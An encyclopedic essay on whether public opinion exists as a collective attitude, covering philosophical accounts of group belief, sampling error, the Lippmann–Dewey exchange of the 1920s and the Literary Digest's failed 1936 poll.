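# Whether public opinion exists as a collective attitude

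## What it could mean for a public to hold an opinion

In ordinary speech, public opinion is what the people of a country think about matters that concern them all. Governments, newspapers and campaigners now learn about it mostly from polls. In a poll, or sample survey, interviewers ask the same questions of people chosen to represent a whole population, and each answer counts equally apart from some statistical weighting. The result is a distribution of individual answers, or aggregate opinion. In 1987 the American political scientist Philip Converse wrote that "one person, one vote" had become the baseline definition of public opinion around the world (cited in Arnold 2007, *Tönnies’ Concept of Public Opinion and Its Utility for the Academic Field*).

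Critics object that a distribution of answers is one thing and an attitude that a group holds is another. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what one takes a poll result to mean. Suppose a poll finds that 60% of a country's adults favour a policy, say a tax on sugary drinks. Someone reading the result might take it to support any of four claims:

- Most individuals in the country favour the tax.
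- Organised opinion is pressing for it.
- People know that they share this view.
- People would favour the tax after informed discussion.

Only the claim about individuals comes close to following from the figure, and only if people's answers express what they really think. The other claims can be false even when that one is true. The social psychologist Floyd Allport gave an early example in *Toward a Science of Public Opinion* (1937). A national poll had found that a substantial majority of Americans favoured birth control, yet legislatures had mostly done nothing. Allport guessed that few in the majority felt the need acutely enough to organise against a minority who opposed it very intensely.

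The question about the tax doesn't show whether people know that they agree, because it leaves out their beliefs about one another. In *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, the philosopher Christian List defines a common attitude as one where every member of a group holds the attitude, every member believes that every other member holds it, every member believes that every other member believes this, and so on. No nation meets that standard over a tax, and a 60% majority fails even the first condition. A looser standard is more useful for polls. It requires that most people favour the tax and that most people know this. Even the second part of that can fail, because people in a majority sometimes don't realise that they are in one.

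The claim about informed discussion is hypothetical, and it has a long history. *Policing Opinions* (Beaud and Kaufmann, 1999) attributes to the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas a conception of public opinion as a democratic procedure in which people decide how to live together by weighing arguments openly. Allport distrusted such ideas. He granted that people often reach conclusions in discussion that they would not have reached alone. But he argued that nobody can know of such a conclusion until somebody voices it, and that nobody had a test of whether it was wiser than what people thought before. This is a fair objection to the belief that discussion improves opinion, but it has less force against the simpler claim that people would answer differently after discussion, because a researcher can bring people together, let them talk and ask them again.

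### Attitude, opinion and value

An attitude is a lasting tendency to judge something favourably or unfavourably. An opinion is what a person says, or is ready to say, about a particular issue. The communication scholar Vincent Price, whom Arnold cites, describes opinions as observable verbal responses that vary with the situation and take some thought. He describes attitudes as general, durable, hidden and emotional.

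People can hold attitudes they don't express. Allport's example was the opinion that great numbers of Germans or Italians might have of their rulers and not dare reveal. People can also express opinions with no attitude behind them, as when someone who has never thought about sugary drinks gives an interviewer at the door a polite answer. William Albig, an early student of polling, therefore held that a record of opinions was adequate only if it led to accurate conclusions about the underlying attitudes, according to Splichal in *Political Institutionalisation of Public Opinion Through Polling*.

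Values, such as equality, health and personal freedom, are more general still. They are standards that bear on many issues at once. Allport separated the long-standing "groundwork" of shared beliefs from the "present alignment" of people on a current proposal. He did not call the groundwork a value, but most people would call his main example one. Americans had long accepted the doctrine that all men are created equal. In 1776 advocates of revolution attached it to the war against George III, at first amid much controversy. Between 1830 and 1861 others attached the same doctrine to the case against slavery, and later reformers attached it to the case against child labour and bad working conditions. The German sociologist Ferdinand Tönnies had drawn a similar distinction in 1922 between solid, fluid and gaseous opinion. By solid opinion he meant a nation's agreement on general values, such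 as the rejection of torture. He thought this agreement loses its solidity when people apply it to particular political events.

The usual view that values outlast opinions has some historical support, but it is also partly true by definition, since nobody would call something a value if it vanished whenever the question changed. People's answers to a policy poll don't directly show their values. One supporter of a drinks tax may care about health, while another wants the revenue. An opponent may care about health just as much but think the tax will not work.

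### Population, mass and public

A population is everyone who meets some criterion, such as being an adult resident of France. Its members need have nothing else in common, and List notes that one can ascribe an aggregate attitude to a generation whose members share only their dates of birth. A mass is a large number of people who do the same thing separately. The sociologist Herbert Blumer, in *Public Opinion and Public Opinion Polling*, gives as examples casting ballots, buying toothpaste and going to the cinema. A public, in Blumer's sense, is a group of people who face an issue, divide over how to meet it and discuss it. The French sociologist Gabriel Tarde stressed that members of a public, who may never meet, are each aware of sharing an idea or a wish with a great many others at the same time.

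A pollster who samples a population may therefore reach very few members of a public. The public for the drinks tax might consist of several thousand doctors, manufacturers, shopkeepers and campaigners, in a population of millions, most of whom have never discussed it.

Allport thought researchers could do without the notion of a public. If a public is the set of people with a common interest, and opinion follows interest, then the public for an opinion is whoever holds it, and the definition is circular. If publics overlap, a shopkeeper with a diabetic son belongs to two of them, and the researcher has no rule for which one to count him in. These objections work well against publics defined by a common interest. Blumer's public includes both sides of a dispute, so its definition avoids the circularity, but its members are still hard to identify.

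### Two accounts of a group's view

Philosophers have asked more generally what it takes for a group to have a view. Anthony Quinton gave the plainest answer in "Social Objects" (1975), where he held that ascribing a belief or attitude to a group is an indirect way of ascribing it to its members. In his example, which List quotes, saying that the industrial working class is determined to resist laws against trade unions means that all or most industrial workers are. Philosophers call this the summative account. It fits polling closely and rules out a group mind.

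The main difficulty in treating a nation's opinion as what most of its people think is deciding what counts as "most". If 60% of people favour a tax, the nation favours it under simple majority rule but not under a two-thirds rule. List argues that there is no fact about a group's aggregate attitude until someone has settled on a rule. He cites the political scientist William Riker, who argued in 1982 that there is no "will of the people" apart from the voting procedure that generates it. Majority views can also contradict each other even when each individual's views are consistent. List shows this with three people and two abstract propositions, and the same pattern can arise in a country that divides into three equal parts.

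| | Hospitals need more money | Taxes should not rise | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One third | Yes | No | No |
| One third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two thirds of citizens accept each statement, and two thirds reject the combination. Each citizen's views are consistent, but a person who held all three majority views would contradict themselves. A follower of Quinton can accept this, since he regarded talk of a group's mind as metaphor and a metaphor need not be coherent. But then a government cannot treat "what the nation wants" as it would treat one person's wishes.

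Margaret Gilbert (1987), in *Modelling collective belief*, argued that a summative account misses what people ordinarily mean when they say that a group believes something. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* describes a case that is difficult for such an account. Every member of a philosophy department privately thinks that eating meat is immoral, but none of them says so for fear of the others. It would be odd to say that the department thinks eating meat is immoral.

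One way to repair the simple summative account is to require that the members also know they agree. Gilbert objects with the example of two committees, one on office dress and one on the telephones, that have exactly the same members. All of them think spandex is unsuitable for the office, and all know that they all think so. Yet the dress committee can believe that spandex is unsuitable while the telephone committee does not. Angelo Corlett has defended the simple summative account against such examples, but according to the encyclopedia, most theorists side with Gilbert.

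Her own account rests on joint commitment. Townsend's *Joint Commitment and Collective Belief* quotes her formula that the members of a population collectively believe something if and only if they "are jointly committed to believe" it "as a body". A joint commitment forms when each person expresses willingness to take part in it with the others, by words or sometimes by silence, and everyone knows that everyone has. After that, no member can cancel it alone. The encyclopedia gives the example of a construction company that has agreed to build a house. If Joe walks off the site, the commitment stands and his workmates are entitled to rebuke him. When the commitment is to a belief, members must not contradict the group's view while speaking as members, but they need not hold it personally. A committee member who disagrees can say so by starting with "I personally believe".

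This account is too demanding to apply to a nation. Raimo Tuomela objected that it suits reading clubs and small committees better than large organisations, because a worker on an IBM assembly line has never expressed willingness to join in believing that profits fell this year. Gilbert suggests that a convention could make the board's belief count as the company's. The equivalent of the board for a country would be its parliament or government, but a poll of citizens does not measure what either believes. Respondents answer separately and are mostly strangers to one another. If one of them turns against the drinks tax next week, her fellow citizens have no grounds to rebuke her for breaking a commitment. So on Gilbert's account, even a poll showing 100% in favour would not establish a collective belief.

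Mohammad Shokri, a philosopher at the University of Calgary, takes a middle position, proposing that a group believes something when a large enough majority of its members believe it for reasons to do with the group, and also believe that the majority of the group believes it. A nation could meet those conditions, and a pollster could test for them by asking respondents about their reasons and what they think others believe.

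### What sampling settles

None of these disputes is about whether 1,000 people can stand for 50 million. If a pollster draws respondents at random, so that every adult has the same chance of selection, the percentage will vary a little from one draw to the next, and the size of that variation is easy to work out. For a share *p* in a sample of *n* people, the standard error, which is the typical distance between a sample's result and the true figure, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). About 95% of samples fall within 1.96 standard errors of the truth. With 1,000 respondents and a result of 50%, that gives

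1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.031,

or 3.1 percentage points either way. The margin is widest at 50%. At 60% it is 3.0 points, so the range runs from 57% to 63%, comfortably above half. The size of the country makes almost no difference as long as it is much larger than the sample. Halving the margin takes four times as many respondents. The formula covers only the luck of the draw. It leaves out people who refuse to take part, and it leaves out response effects, the changes in answers that come from the wording, order or format of the questions.

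The main critics of polling accept its arithmetic but dispute what the pollster has sampled. Albig thought sampling was a rather simple problem compared with measuring attitudes. Blumer accepted that a sample can represent separate individuals but denied that public opinion is made up of them. He placed the "inherent deficiency" of polling in its sampling procedure, yet called the same procedure "eminently suited" to forecasting elections, where each ballot has equal weight.

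### Three charges against the poll

One objection is that individuals lack the attitudes the pollster reports. Albig complained that pollsters made too much of opinion on hundreds of issues where no significant opinion existed, and Converse later called answers from people with no attitude on the matter "nonattitudes". If the objection holds for the drinks tax, it undermines even the modest claim that most individuals favour it. A bigger sample would not help, since it would only estimate more precisely how many people say yes.

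A critic can instead accept that individuals' attitudes are real but deny that they add up to a collective one. Blumer's objection takes this form, as does any argument from Gilbert's account. On this view, the claim about most individuals stands, but a politician is wrong to restate "60% of adults" as "the country".

The remaining charge is that surveys help to create the opinion they report. Beaud and Kaufmann cite the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu for the view that public opinion exists only as an artefact that serves political legitimation. Splichal summarises a related argument made in the 1980s by the American political scientist Benjamin Ginsberg. Before polls, people had to make some effort to express their opinions. The pollster now makes that effort for them and also chooses the subject, so a spontaneous assertion becomes a constrained response to someone else's question.

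This charge can refer to two different processes. An interviewer may prompt an answer that the respondent did not have before being asked. Publishing the results may also change opinion, even if every answer was sincere. Allport described the second process with newspaper editors, who strengthen a view among their readers by presenting it as public opinion, then grow bolder as the readers come to agree. He also imagined the public suddenly learning that a great majority of citizens had long privately wished to strip the Supreme Court of its power to strike down laws. The majority would already have existed, but news of it would immediately change the Court's position.

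## Lippmann and Dewey on whether a competent public exists, 1922–1927

In the 1920s, before anyone had run a national sample survey, two American writers asked whether the citizens of a large industrial country could form a competent opinion on its affairs. Walter Lippmann, a journalist, thought they could not, and that supporters of democracy should stop expecting it of them. The philosopher John Dewey agreed with much of this, but thought people could still form a public if they had better means of finding out what was happening to them.

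### Acting on a picture

Lippmann's *Public Opinion* (1922) starts from the fact that people act on what they believe about the world, while most of what matters in politics happens out of their sight. The first chapter, *The World Outside and the Pictures in Our Heads*, opens on an island where a few English, French and German people lived in 1914. No cable reached the island, and the mail steamer came once every sixty days. When it arrived in mid-September, the islanders were eager to hear the verdict in a French murder trial. They learned instead that their countries had been at war for over six weeks. During those weeks they had kept treating one another as friends, which was reasonable given what they believed.

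A newspaper reader on the mainland gets his news sooner, but Lippmann thought his position was much the same. He can't see the event himself, and somebody else decides what to report and how to word it. In one of the book's stories, retold by the American political website The Bulwark, French generals spend hours adjusting a press release on the disastrous third day of a battle. The reader then interprets the report using stereotypes, ready-made ideas of what a general or a striker or a foreigner is like, most of which he got from other people. They direct his attention to some details and fill in what the report left out. Lippmann called the resulting picture of the event a pseudo-environment. The reader's feelings and decisions respond to this picture, but his vote takes effect in the real world, where it may do something quite different from what he intended.

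Good intentions don't solve this problem. In *The Phantom Public*, Lippmann (1925) told a fable about a professor who walks into a tree in the woods at twilight, raises his hat and apologises to it. The professor is polite, but he has mistaken a tree for a person. A voter who has to judge the Fordney-McCumber tariff, the American law of 1922 that raised import duties, is in a worse position because he can't check his judgment by looking again, as the professor can.

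This is also a difficulty for polls. Two people may tell an interviewer that they oppose a tariff while having different tariffs in mind, neither of which is the one Congress passed.

### Outsiders who take sides

In the later book Lippmann wrote that democratic theory expected such people to be omnicompetent citizens, who know what is going on and have an opinion worth expressing on every question before a self-governing community. He could not meet this standard himself, although public business was his main interest and he spent most of his time watching it. He had never met a president or a professor of political science who came near it. Lippmann associated the ideal with Thomas Jefferson, according to Public Discourse (2012), an American online journal. Jefferson had in mind a democracy the size of a village, where everyone knew their surroundings.

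Lippmann's main argument is that citizens don't have time to keep up with every public problem. He had read a civics textbook that covered banking problems, labour problems, rural problems and a dozen sub-problems of the city, but never suggested how someone with a job and children could follow them all. A citizen who is thinking about the Brooklyn subways can't also be thinking about the Manchurian railway. Schools can't fix this, because the problems they teach in 1925 will have changed by the time their pupils are voting in 1935. More elections don't help either, because asking people for their opinion more often doesn't give them more time to form one.

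Lippmann supported this with turnout figures. Turnout at American presidential elections fell from 80.75% of eligible voters in 1896 to 52.36% in 1920, while reformers were giving voters more things to vote on. But the number of eligible voters had tripled in those years, partly because women had gained the vote, so the fall doesn't show that existing voters were losing interest. Charles Merriam and Harvey Gosnell of the University of Chicago had collected more direct evidence by interviewing thousands of people about the city's 1923 mayoral election, in which only 723,000 of about 1.4 million eligible Chicagoans voted. By Lippmann's account, some 30% of the abstainers said they had faced a difficulty they couldn't overcome, such as illness, and about a quarter of those interviewed said they were not interested at all.

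Lippmann then distinguished agents from bystanders. Agents are directly involved in an affair, know its details and can do something about it. A public consists of the people who take an interest in the affair and "can affect it only by supporting or opposing the actors". Its membership changes with the issue. In a railway strike the public may be the farmers who depend on the line, and in a dispute over farm tariffs it may include the railwaymen who were on strike. He thought the idea of a fixed public that directs the course of events was "a mere phantom".

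On Lippmann's theory, a vote is a promise of support. It doesn't express what the voter thinks, which would take hours. People may choose the same candidate for different reasons, wise or foolish, and their votes count the same. Before they can act together, somebody has to reduce the many things they want to two or three alternatives. Lippmann thought leaders do this with symbols, which detach people's feelings from particular ideas and then bring those feelings together. A slogan about the nation's honour, for instance, can unite people who would disagree about every policy towards neighbouring countries. In this unflattering account of how collective opinion forms, the resulting unity may be strong enough to win an election even if nobody held the winning view before a leader proposed it.

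Since outsiders can't judge a dispute on its merits, he proposed some questions that they could answer without understanding its substance:

- Are the people who live under a rule openly protesting against it, or breaking it often?
- Which side is least willing to submit its whole claim to an inquiry and abide by the result?
- Does a proposed new rule say how to interpret it, how to amend it by consent, and how much notice people must have of a change?

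Lippmann thought the most generally useful test was whether a party to a dispute would submit to an inquiry. He also wanted free debate, chiefly because opponents expose one another's private interests, though he doubted that the audience would learn who was right. Where none of these tests applied, he advised outsiders to stay out.

### People caught up in other people's dealings

In *The Public and Its Problems*, Dewey (1927) began with the effects people have on one another. If a deal affects only the two people who make it, it is private. Often it also affects others who had no part in it. Dewey defined a public as "all those who are affected by the indirect consequences of transactions" seriously enough that people think somebody should manage those consequences systematically.

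Dewey's example is the blood feud. One man injures another, the victim takes revenge, and at first the quarrel concerns only the two of them. Then relatives and friends join in on both sides, and it may go on for generations. When the people caught up in it recognise the harm, they have a common interest in stopping it, and they set up some form of settlement. Officials look after such an interest on everyone's behalf. Particular people, rather than the public as a single agent, decide whether to grow wheat or go to war, and Dewey thought that philosophers who searched for a collective will behind them had been looking in the wrong place.

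By this definition the United States had a great many publics, but their members could not recognise that they belonged to one. Dewey blamed the machine age, which had spread the effects of people's dealings much further than their knowledge of them. During the First World War, for example, high demand and political appeals led American farmers to grow more. Prices rose, and many farmers took on mortgages. After the war, impoverished countries could no longer afford the food, while the farmers' costs had gone up and their debts remained. The farmers had no more control over all this than over the climate, and hardly knew the economic relations that had caused it. Dewey wrote that such consequences are "felt rather than perceived", meaning that people suffer them without being able to trace them to their origins.

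Even when people knew what was affecting them, the question was often too technical for them to judge. The government had acquired a plant at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, to make nitrogen for fertiliser and explosives, and deciding what to do with it required some knowledge of chemistry, farming, industry and finance. By the time voters might have studied the matter, inventors had found cheaper methods. Political institutions also lagged behind. State legislatures, for example, could not effectively regulate railways that had grown into systems crossing many states. And people found other subjects, such as actresses and motor cars, more amusing to talk about than politics. Dewey concluded that there was "too much public", scattered into overlapping groups with little to hold them together.

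Dewey agreed that nobody was omnicompetent, a term he credited to Lippmann. But he thought the old ideal of the omnicompetent citizen rested on a false psychology, in which each person acquires knowledge alone, through their own contact with things. He argued that what anyone knows depends on methods, tools and traditions that come from other people, so the ignorance of individuals doesn't settle what they could come to know together. This is probably Dewey's best argument against Lippmann, though it shows only that a better-informed public is possible.

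To help a competent public form, Dewey wanted investigators to trace social harms to their sources continuously, and quickly enough for the findings to matter. He complained that the social sciences produced their results too late, and that newspapers reported crimes and accidents as isolated shocks, without explaining what had led to them. He thought the findings of a genuine social science would appear in the daily press.

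The findings then had to reach people in terms of what they themselves did and suffered. Dewey took seriously a distinction that an acquaintance with little schooling had drawn between things being found out and things being known. A community does not yet know a fact that only a few specialists have established. He also thought that communication changes what people want. Once they share words for what they are doing to one another, they can pursue a result as something that "we" want. He was willing to call this a general will, but only as a metaphor. Such a will requires much more than most people giving the same answer to a question.

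Dewey acknowledged that he had not explained how the conditions he described might come about. He claimed only that they were indispensable, not that they would be enough.

### A polluted river

Suppose a paper mill discharges waste into a river. Downstream, in another county, a town draws its drinking water from the river and fishermen are catching less than they used to. Nobody there has any dealings with the mill.

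At this stage Lippmann's public has nothing to do, because he held that the public knows of a problem only when somebody objects. If the fishermen then accuse the mill and the mill denies everything, both are parties to the dispute, though each will probably claim to speak for the public. The public is everyone else who takes an interest and can back one side or the other, such as voters and newspaper readers. It can include the townspeople even though they have a stake in the dispute because they drink the water, since Lippmann counted farmers as the public in a strike on the railway that served them.

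The townspeople can't tell what the waste does to fish, but they can see whether the mill will let an independent chemist take samples and will accept what he finds. If the mill refuses and the fishermen agree, the townspeople should back the fishermen. If both agree, the test doesn't show them which side to back. If the authorities later proposed a ban on "harmful" discharges, the townspeople could see that this was a bad rule because it didn't define harm or name anyone to decide. At its best, their opinion would be that the mill must submit to an inquiry and follow a clear rule, but they would have no view on how much waste is too much.

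Dewey's public would include the fishermen and everyone who drinks the water, or at least they would have the makings of a public before they had heard of the mill. At first they know only that catches are down and children are falling ill, and most of them may blame the town's old pipes. Dewey would not have accepted that belief as public opinion in the full sense, however many people shared it, because nobody has traced the harm to its source. Then a chemist traces it to the mill. The local paper prints her measurements every week and explains what is safe to drink, and the fishermen and the parents discover that they have the same problem. They press for an authority that covers the whole river, since their own county can't regulate a mill in the next one. They can now judge what should happen, but they might well disagree about whether to close the mill or keep it open and pay for filters.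 Dewey expected honest differences over policy even among people who knew the same facts.

The example shows a serious weakness in Lippmann's theory, because people who don't know what is making them ill can't protest against it. He held that, as far as the public is concerned, any rule is right if everyone involved agrees to it, so an undetected poison would not be a public problem. His tests also rely on the second-hand reports he had warned about in 1922. The townspeople will learn from a newspaper whether the mill has refused an inquiry, and the mill may be one of that newspaper's advertisers.

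Dewey's theory handles hidden harm better but requires more attention from people. Lippmann had already pointed out that almost nobody read the accounts railways published, apart from some executives, bankers, officials and shippers. He guessed that if radio let everyone listen to all the work of government, they would tune in to the Prince of Wales instead. Dewey hoped that skilled presentation, which he regarded as an art, would make people care about the results of inquiry. That seems plausible for parents reading about their own drinking water, but less so for people reading their hundredth report on some other subject.

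Suppose that, before the chemist arrives, a pollster asks the townspeople whether the mill should halve its discharge. Lippmann would object that outsiders can't make that judgement, and Dewey that they can't make it yet. Neither would treat the resulting percentage as the opinion of a public, because neither believed that a public mind already existed. Lippmann insisted that only individuals think, and Dewey also denied that any "mysterious collective agency" makes decisions.

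Lippmann and Dewey disagreed about whether people can form a shared judgement of an issue on its merits. Lippmann thought outsiders would mostly remain outsiders, although he allowed that practice and better tests might extend what they could judge. Dewey thought people who had only been victims of distant events could learn to understand and control those events. The question is partly factual, and researchers have since gathered evidence on it, including Philip Converse's repeated interviews with American voters in the 1950s and experiments in organised discussion such as America in One Room.

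### Whether there was a debate

Scholars of journalism and politics often refer to these books as the "Lippmann–Dewey debate". In 2008 the media scholar Michael Schudson argued that no such debate had taken place. In his view, later writers, most of them in the 1980s and 1990s, had largely constructed it and had turned Lippmann into an enemy of democracy in the process. Schudson attributed much of this to James Carey, an influential historian of communication.

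What the two men published supports this well. Dewey reviewed both of Lippmann's books, and *Die Öffentlichkeit und ihre Probleme* (2024), a German edition of Dewey's own book, prints the two reviews before the main text. But in that book Dewey drew on Lippmann at least as much as he opposed him, and he acknowledged the debt in a note. Lippmann seems never to have replied in print. His attack on the omnicompetent citizen was not especially contentious either. A reviewer of *The Phantom Public* in VQR, an American literary quarterly, was "in complete agreement" with Lippmann up to that point.

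Lippmann wrote that "we must abandon the notion that the people govern", but in the same book he also rejected rule by a superior few. He thought critics of democracy who divided mankind into the masterful and the ignorant had mistaken a difference of position for a difference of ability. In his example, an excellent car manufacturer talks nonsense about politics because he is an outsider there like anyone else. He thought even government officials were largely outsiders to the problems they dealt with, and he preferred settlements that the parties reached themselves. He is still accused of opposing democracy, and Public Discourse presents him as rejecting the belief that a public can be enlightened.

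Dewey forcefully stated the case for experts, though he is reputed to have championed the people against them. The argument was that questions of sanitation, housing and taxation are as technical as the design of an engine, so it makes no sense to settle them by vote. Dewey answered that conflicting forces in society have to be reconciled before technicians can start work.

So it is misleading to present the two books as a contest between expert rule and democracy. It still makes sense to read them together, because Dewey knew Lippmann's argument when he wrote and reached a different conclusion about what citizens can learn to do. Their definitions of a public also lead to different survey designs. A pollster who followed Lippmann would ask people which side they backed, but not about the details of policy. One who followed Dewey would first have to find out whom the mill's waste affects,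 and then sample them.

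## The 1936 election and how polls came to stand for public opinion

When Lippmann and Dewey wrote, nobody had a reliable way of finding out what a whole country thought. American newspapers had run straw polls, informal counts of how people meant to vote, since 1824. The best known was run by the *Literary Digest*, a weekly magazine that had picked the winner of every presidential election since 1916. In 1936 the *Digest* got the election badly wrong, while three market researchers who had questioned far fewer people, George Gallup, Elmo Roper and Archibald Crossley, correctly named the winner. According to *A Gold Mine and a Tool for Democracy* (Igo, 2006), by 1940 an estimated 8 million people were receiving Gallup's reports on "What America Thinks", and pollsters were covering subjects from taxation to venereal disease.

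### Ten million postcards

In 1936, Franklin Roosevelt, the Democratic president, ran against Alf Landon, the Republican governor of Kansas. *"President" Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll* (Lusinchi, 2012) recounts that the Literary Digest mailed about 10 million ballot cards. Most went to people listed in telephone directories and car registrations, and the rest to people on club rosters, voter rolls and similar lists. Nearly 2.4 million cards came back. The Digest published the final totals in *Landon, 1,293,669; Roosevelt, 972,897* (1936). Landon had 54% of all the returned ballots, or 57% of those for the two main candidates. The editors printed the returns "neither weighted, adjusted, nor interpreted", and reminded readers that their polls had always been right.

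Roosevelt won with 61% of the vote. The Digest's figures implied 370 electoral votes for Landon, but he won only eight, from Maine and Vermont.

Roosevelt received 62.5% of the votes cast for the two main candidates. The Digest's returns gave him 42.9% and Gallup's forecast gave him 55.7%. DePaul University's *Forecasting the 1936 Presidential Election* puts Gallup's sample at 50,000 people, while Lusinchi cites a 1937 estimate of 125,000. Gallup also predicted the Digest's result from a survey of only 3,000 people, and his figure for Roosevelt was about one percentage point higher than the Digest's.

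The Digest gained little accuracy from its millions of replies. By the formula for sampling error, about 2.3 million ballots for the two candidates give a margin of about 0.06 of a percentage point either way, but the Digest was 19.6 points out. A sample of 50,000 gives a margin of about 0.4 points, and Gallup was 6.8 points out. Both errors came from who ended up in the sample and had little to do with chance.

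### Who was on the lists and who replied

Gallup's explanation of the Digest's failure is still common in textbooks. He argued that during the Depression, people with telephones and cars were better off than average and leaned Republican, and that most poor people never got a card. Lusinchi thinks this is largely wrong. He also points out that Gallup, Roper and Crossley had a stake in this explanation because they were promoting a rival method.

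The best evidence comes from one of Gallup's own polls. In May 1937 his organisation added questions for Don Cahalan, a master's student at the University of Iowa. Interviewers asked people how they had voted, whether they had received a Digest ballot and whether they had sent it in. Lusinchi weighted the answers to match known totals and found that about 54% of voters with a car or a telephone had chosen Roosevelt. Landon led only among those who owned both, and his lead was too small to be statistically significant.

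Lusinchi then estimated how everyone on the mailing lists would have voted. Scaled to 1,000 people who preferred one of the two main candidates, his figures are:

| | On the lists | Returned a card | Return rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| For Roosevelt | 566 | 102 | 18% |
| For Landon | 434 | 136 | 31% |
| Total | 1,000 | 238 | 24% |

Roosevelt had a clear majority among the people on the lists but lost it in the replies because his supporters were much less likely to respond. On these figures, the choice of lists accounts for 5.9 points of the error, and nonresponse accounts for the other 13.7.

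The exact split between the lists and non-response is uncertain. Gallup's interviewers had picked their own respondents within quotas, and 64% of those who remembered getting a Digest ballot said they had returned it, when the true rate was 24%. Lusinchi had to guess how far to correct the answers of people who had not replied. The political scientist Peverill Squire had earlier attributed 11 points of the error to the lists and 7 to non-response, but he had not corrected for the inflated reply rate. For the lists to account for even half the error, Roosevelt's share among non-repliers would have to be about 56%, not the 61% Lusinchi estimates, and that would require roughly twice the correction he made.

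Other evidence also points to non-response. In Chicago, Scranton and Allentown, the Digest had sent cards to registered voters, whether or not they had telephones, and Landon still led in the poll. Only one in five of the Chicagoans replied. In Cedar Rapids, Iowa, Cahalan telephoned a random sample of people from the Digest's list soon after the election, and 80% of them answered his questions. Their votes had split almost evenly between the candidates, as the city's had, but Landon's supporters were twice as likely as Roosevelt's to have returned their cards.

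Lusinchi argues that people who hated Roosevelt's New Deal used the poll to register their anger. The Digest's editors had some warning of this. In 1932 they noticed that too few ballots were coming back from Democrats in Rhode Island and Massachusetts, and they rightly disregarded their figures there. In 1936 they again thought their figures for the two states favoured the Republican too much, but they still expected him to win both. The cards also recorded how people had voted in 1932. Only 48% of those who replied in 1936 had voted for Roosevelt then, compared with 57% of actual voters.

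Gallup did better with a smaller sample because he sought people out instead of relying on those keen enough to write in. He set quotas for state, town or country, sex, age, income and party preference, and sent interviewers to find people who fitted them, including people living on relief. But his sample still included too few Roosevelt voters. Lusinchi estimates that if everyone on the Digest's lists had replied, the magazine's error would have been 5.9 points, slightly smaller than Gallup's. The election showed that Gallup could name a winner with far fewer people, but it was weaker evidence that his sample accurately represented the electorate.

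### A referendum every week

Gallup and Roper earned most of their money from market research. Gallup had written his doctoral thesis on which parts of a newspaper people read, and then worked for an advertising agency. In 1935 he began selling newspapers a regular poll on public issues, called "America Speaks". Sixty papers bought it that year, and 106 were buying it by 1940.

Election forecasts served as advertising for pollsters' other work. Igo explains that corporate clients had no good way to check a survey of their customers, so they treated an accurate election forecast as proof that the pollster's figures on other subjects were sound. Newspapers that bought the issue polls could reason the same way. Gallup said in 1949 that forecasting elections was useful only for checking the method.

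A correct forecast does show that the sample resembled the people who voted, and that respondents were mostly willing to tell a stranger their choice. But an election is an unusually easy subject for a poll. Respondents choose between two well-known people after months of campaigning, and will soon have to make the same choice for real. Someone asked about a neutrality law may never have thought about it, and there will be no official count to check the answer against. Alfred Politz, a market researcher, complained in 1948 that getting the ratio of Roosevelt to Dewey voters right did not prove that anyone could get the ratio of butter purchases right. Blumer went further, objecting that votes and opinions differ in kind.

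Pollsters also put less effort into polls on issues than into election polls. Gallup's 1936 election forecast drew on at least 50,000 people, while the May 1937 poll that Cahalan used had 2,945 respondents.

In *The Pulse of Democracy* (1940), Gallup and Saul Rae presented issue polls as a remedy for the defects of representative government. They argued that legislatures were slow to respond and that party machines and pressure groups were "minorities representing themselves as the majority". Polls would let the American people "speak for themselves" between elections. Gallup liked to quote James Bryce, the British author of *The American Commonwealth* (1888), who had looked forward to a time when the will of the majority would be "ascertainable at all times". *Theory and Technology of Permanent Referendum*, the title of Yudin's (2018) review of the Russian edition of Gallup and Rae's book,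 describes the proposal well.

Polling was attractive because an election is a poor guide to opinion on any one subject. Stuart Rice, an early student of political statistics, observed in *Quantitative Methods in Politics* that elections never cover the whole electorate, since many people don't vote, and don't let those who do vote express themselves fully on even a single subject. A voter who liked Roosevelt's banking laws but disliked his farm policy had only one ballot to express both views, while a poll could ask about each policy separately.

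But in a referendum, unlike a poll, people know the date in advance, hear arguments on both sides and decide whether to take part, and the result usually has some official standing. A pollster's interviewer arrives unannounced with a question that an editor or a client may have wanted answered. The American Historical Association's discussion pamphlet *Are Opinion Polls Useful?* (1946) explained that Bryce expected regular reports of people's views to stimulate debate. He wanted more than a count, and valued opinion that came from citizens "freely and constantly reading, talking, and judging". Gallup could reply that publishing his results gave citizens something to talk about.

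Roper called polls "democracy's auxiliary ballot box" and claimed, as Gallup did, that they were more democratic than elections because they included people who never voted. Roper's survey for *Fortune* magazine did sample all adults, but Gallup mostly designed his samples to match likely voters. In 21 of Gallup's surveys from 1936 and 1937, women made up 34% of respondents. Black Americans made up 1.9%, though they were about a tenth of the population. Southern states prevented many of them from voting. Leaving them out was defensible in an election forecast, since their exclusion from voting would also affect the result. But leaving them out of a report on what America thought treated people who were barred from voting as if they had no opinions.

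### Petitions, newspapers and crowds

Before polls, politicians learned about public opinion by reading newspapers, counting letters and petitions, watching the size and temper of meetings, and listening to party workers and prominent local people. William Benton, an American assistant secretary of state, told pollsters in 1947 that judging the public's mood was one of the oldest political arts, and he named Lincoln and Disraeli among those who had been good at it. His address opens the National Opinion Research Center's *Second International Conference on Public Opinion Research* (1948).

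All of these methods depended on people who had made an effort to be heard or who claimed to speak for others, and those claims were often hard to check. Allport remarked in 1940 that hardly any campaign or lobby ended without claiming that public opinion was overwhelmingly on its side.

In the previous year, Benton's department had received 45,000 letters supporting particular policies, besides form letters and petitions. The letters could show what worried their writers, but not how many other Americans shared those worries, which polls could estimate. Gallup had just asked a cross-section of the public to name the country's most important problem, and 47% named something in international affairs, up from about 15% in 1945 and 1946. Benton thought such figures made it harder for officials to mistake their own circle's opinion for the public's. In a poll, people who had never written a letter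 or attended a meeting counted equally with people who did both every week, provided the pollster included them in the sample.

A legislator needs both petitions and polls, because a petition shows most of what a poll leaves out. If 50,000 shopkeepers sign a petition against the drinks tax, she learns who will fight the tax, how to reach their leaders and roughly how much effort they will make, but nothing about the rest of the country. If a poll then finds 60% in favour, she learns how the rest of the country answers the question, but not whether any of the 60% would do anything to support the tax. Benton made a similar point when he told the pollsters that the responsible politician's shrewd guess must still guide action, since it had to allow for how strongly people felt and how effective different groups were.

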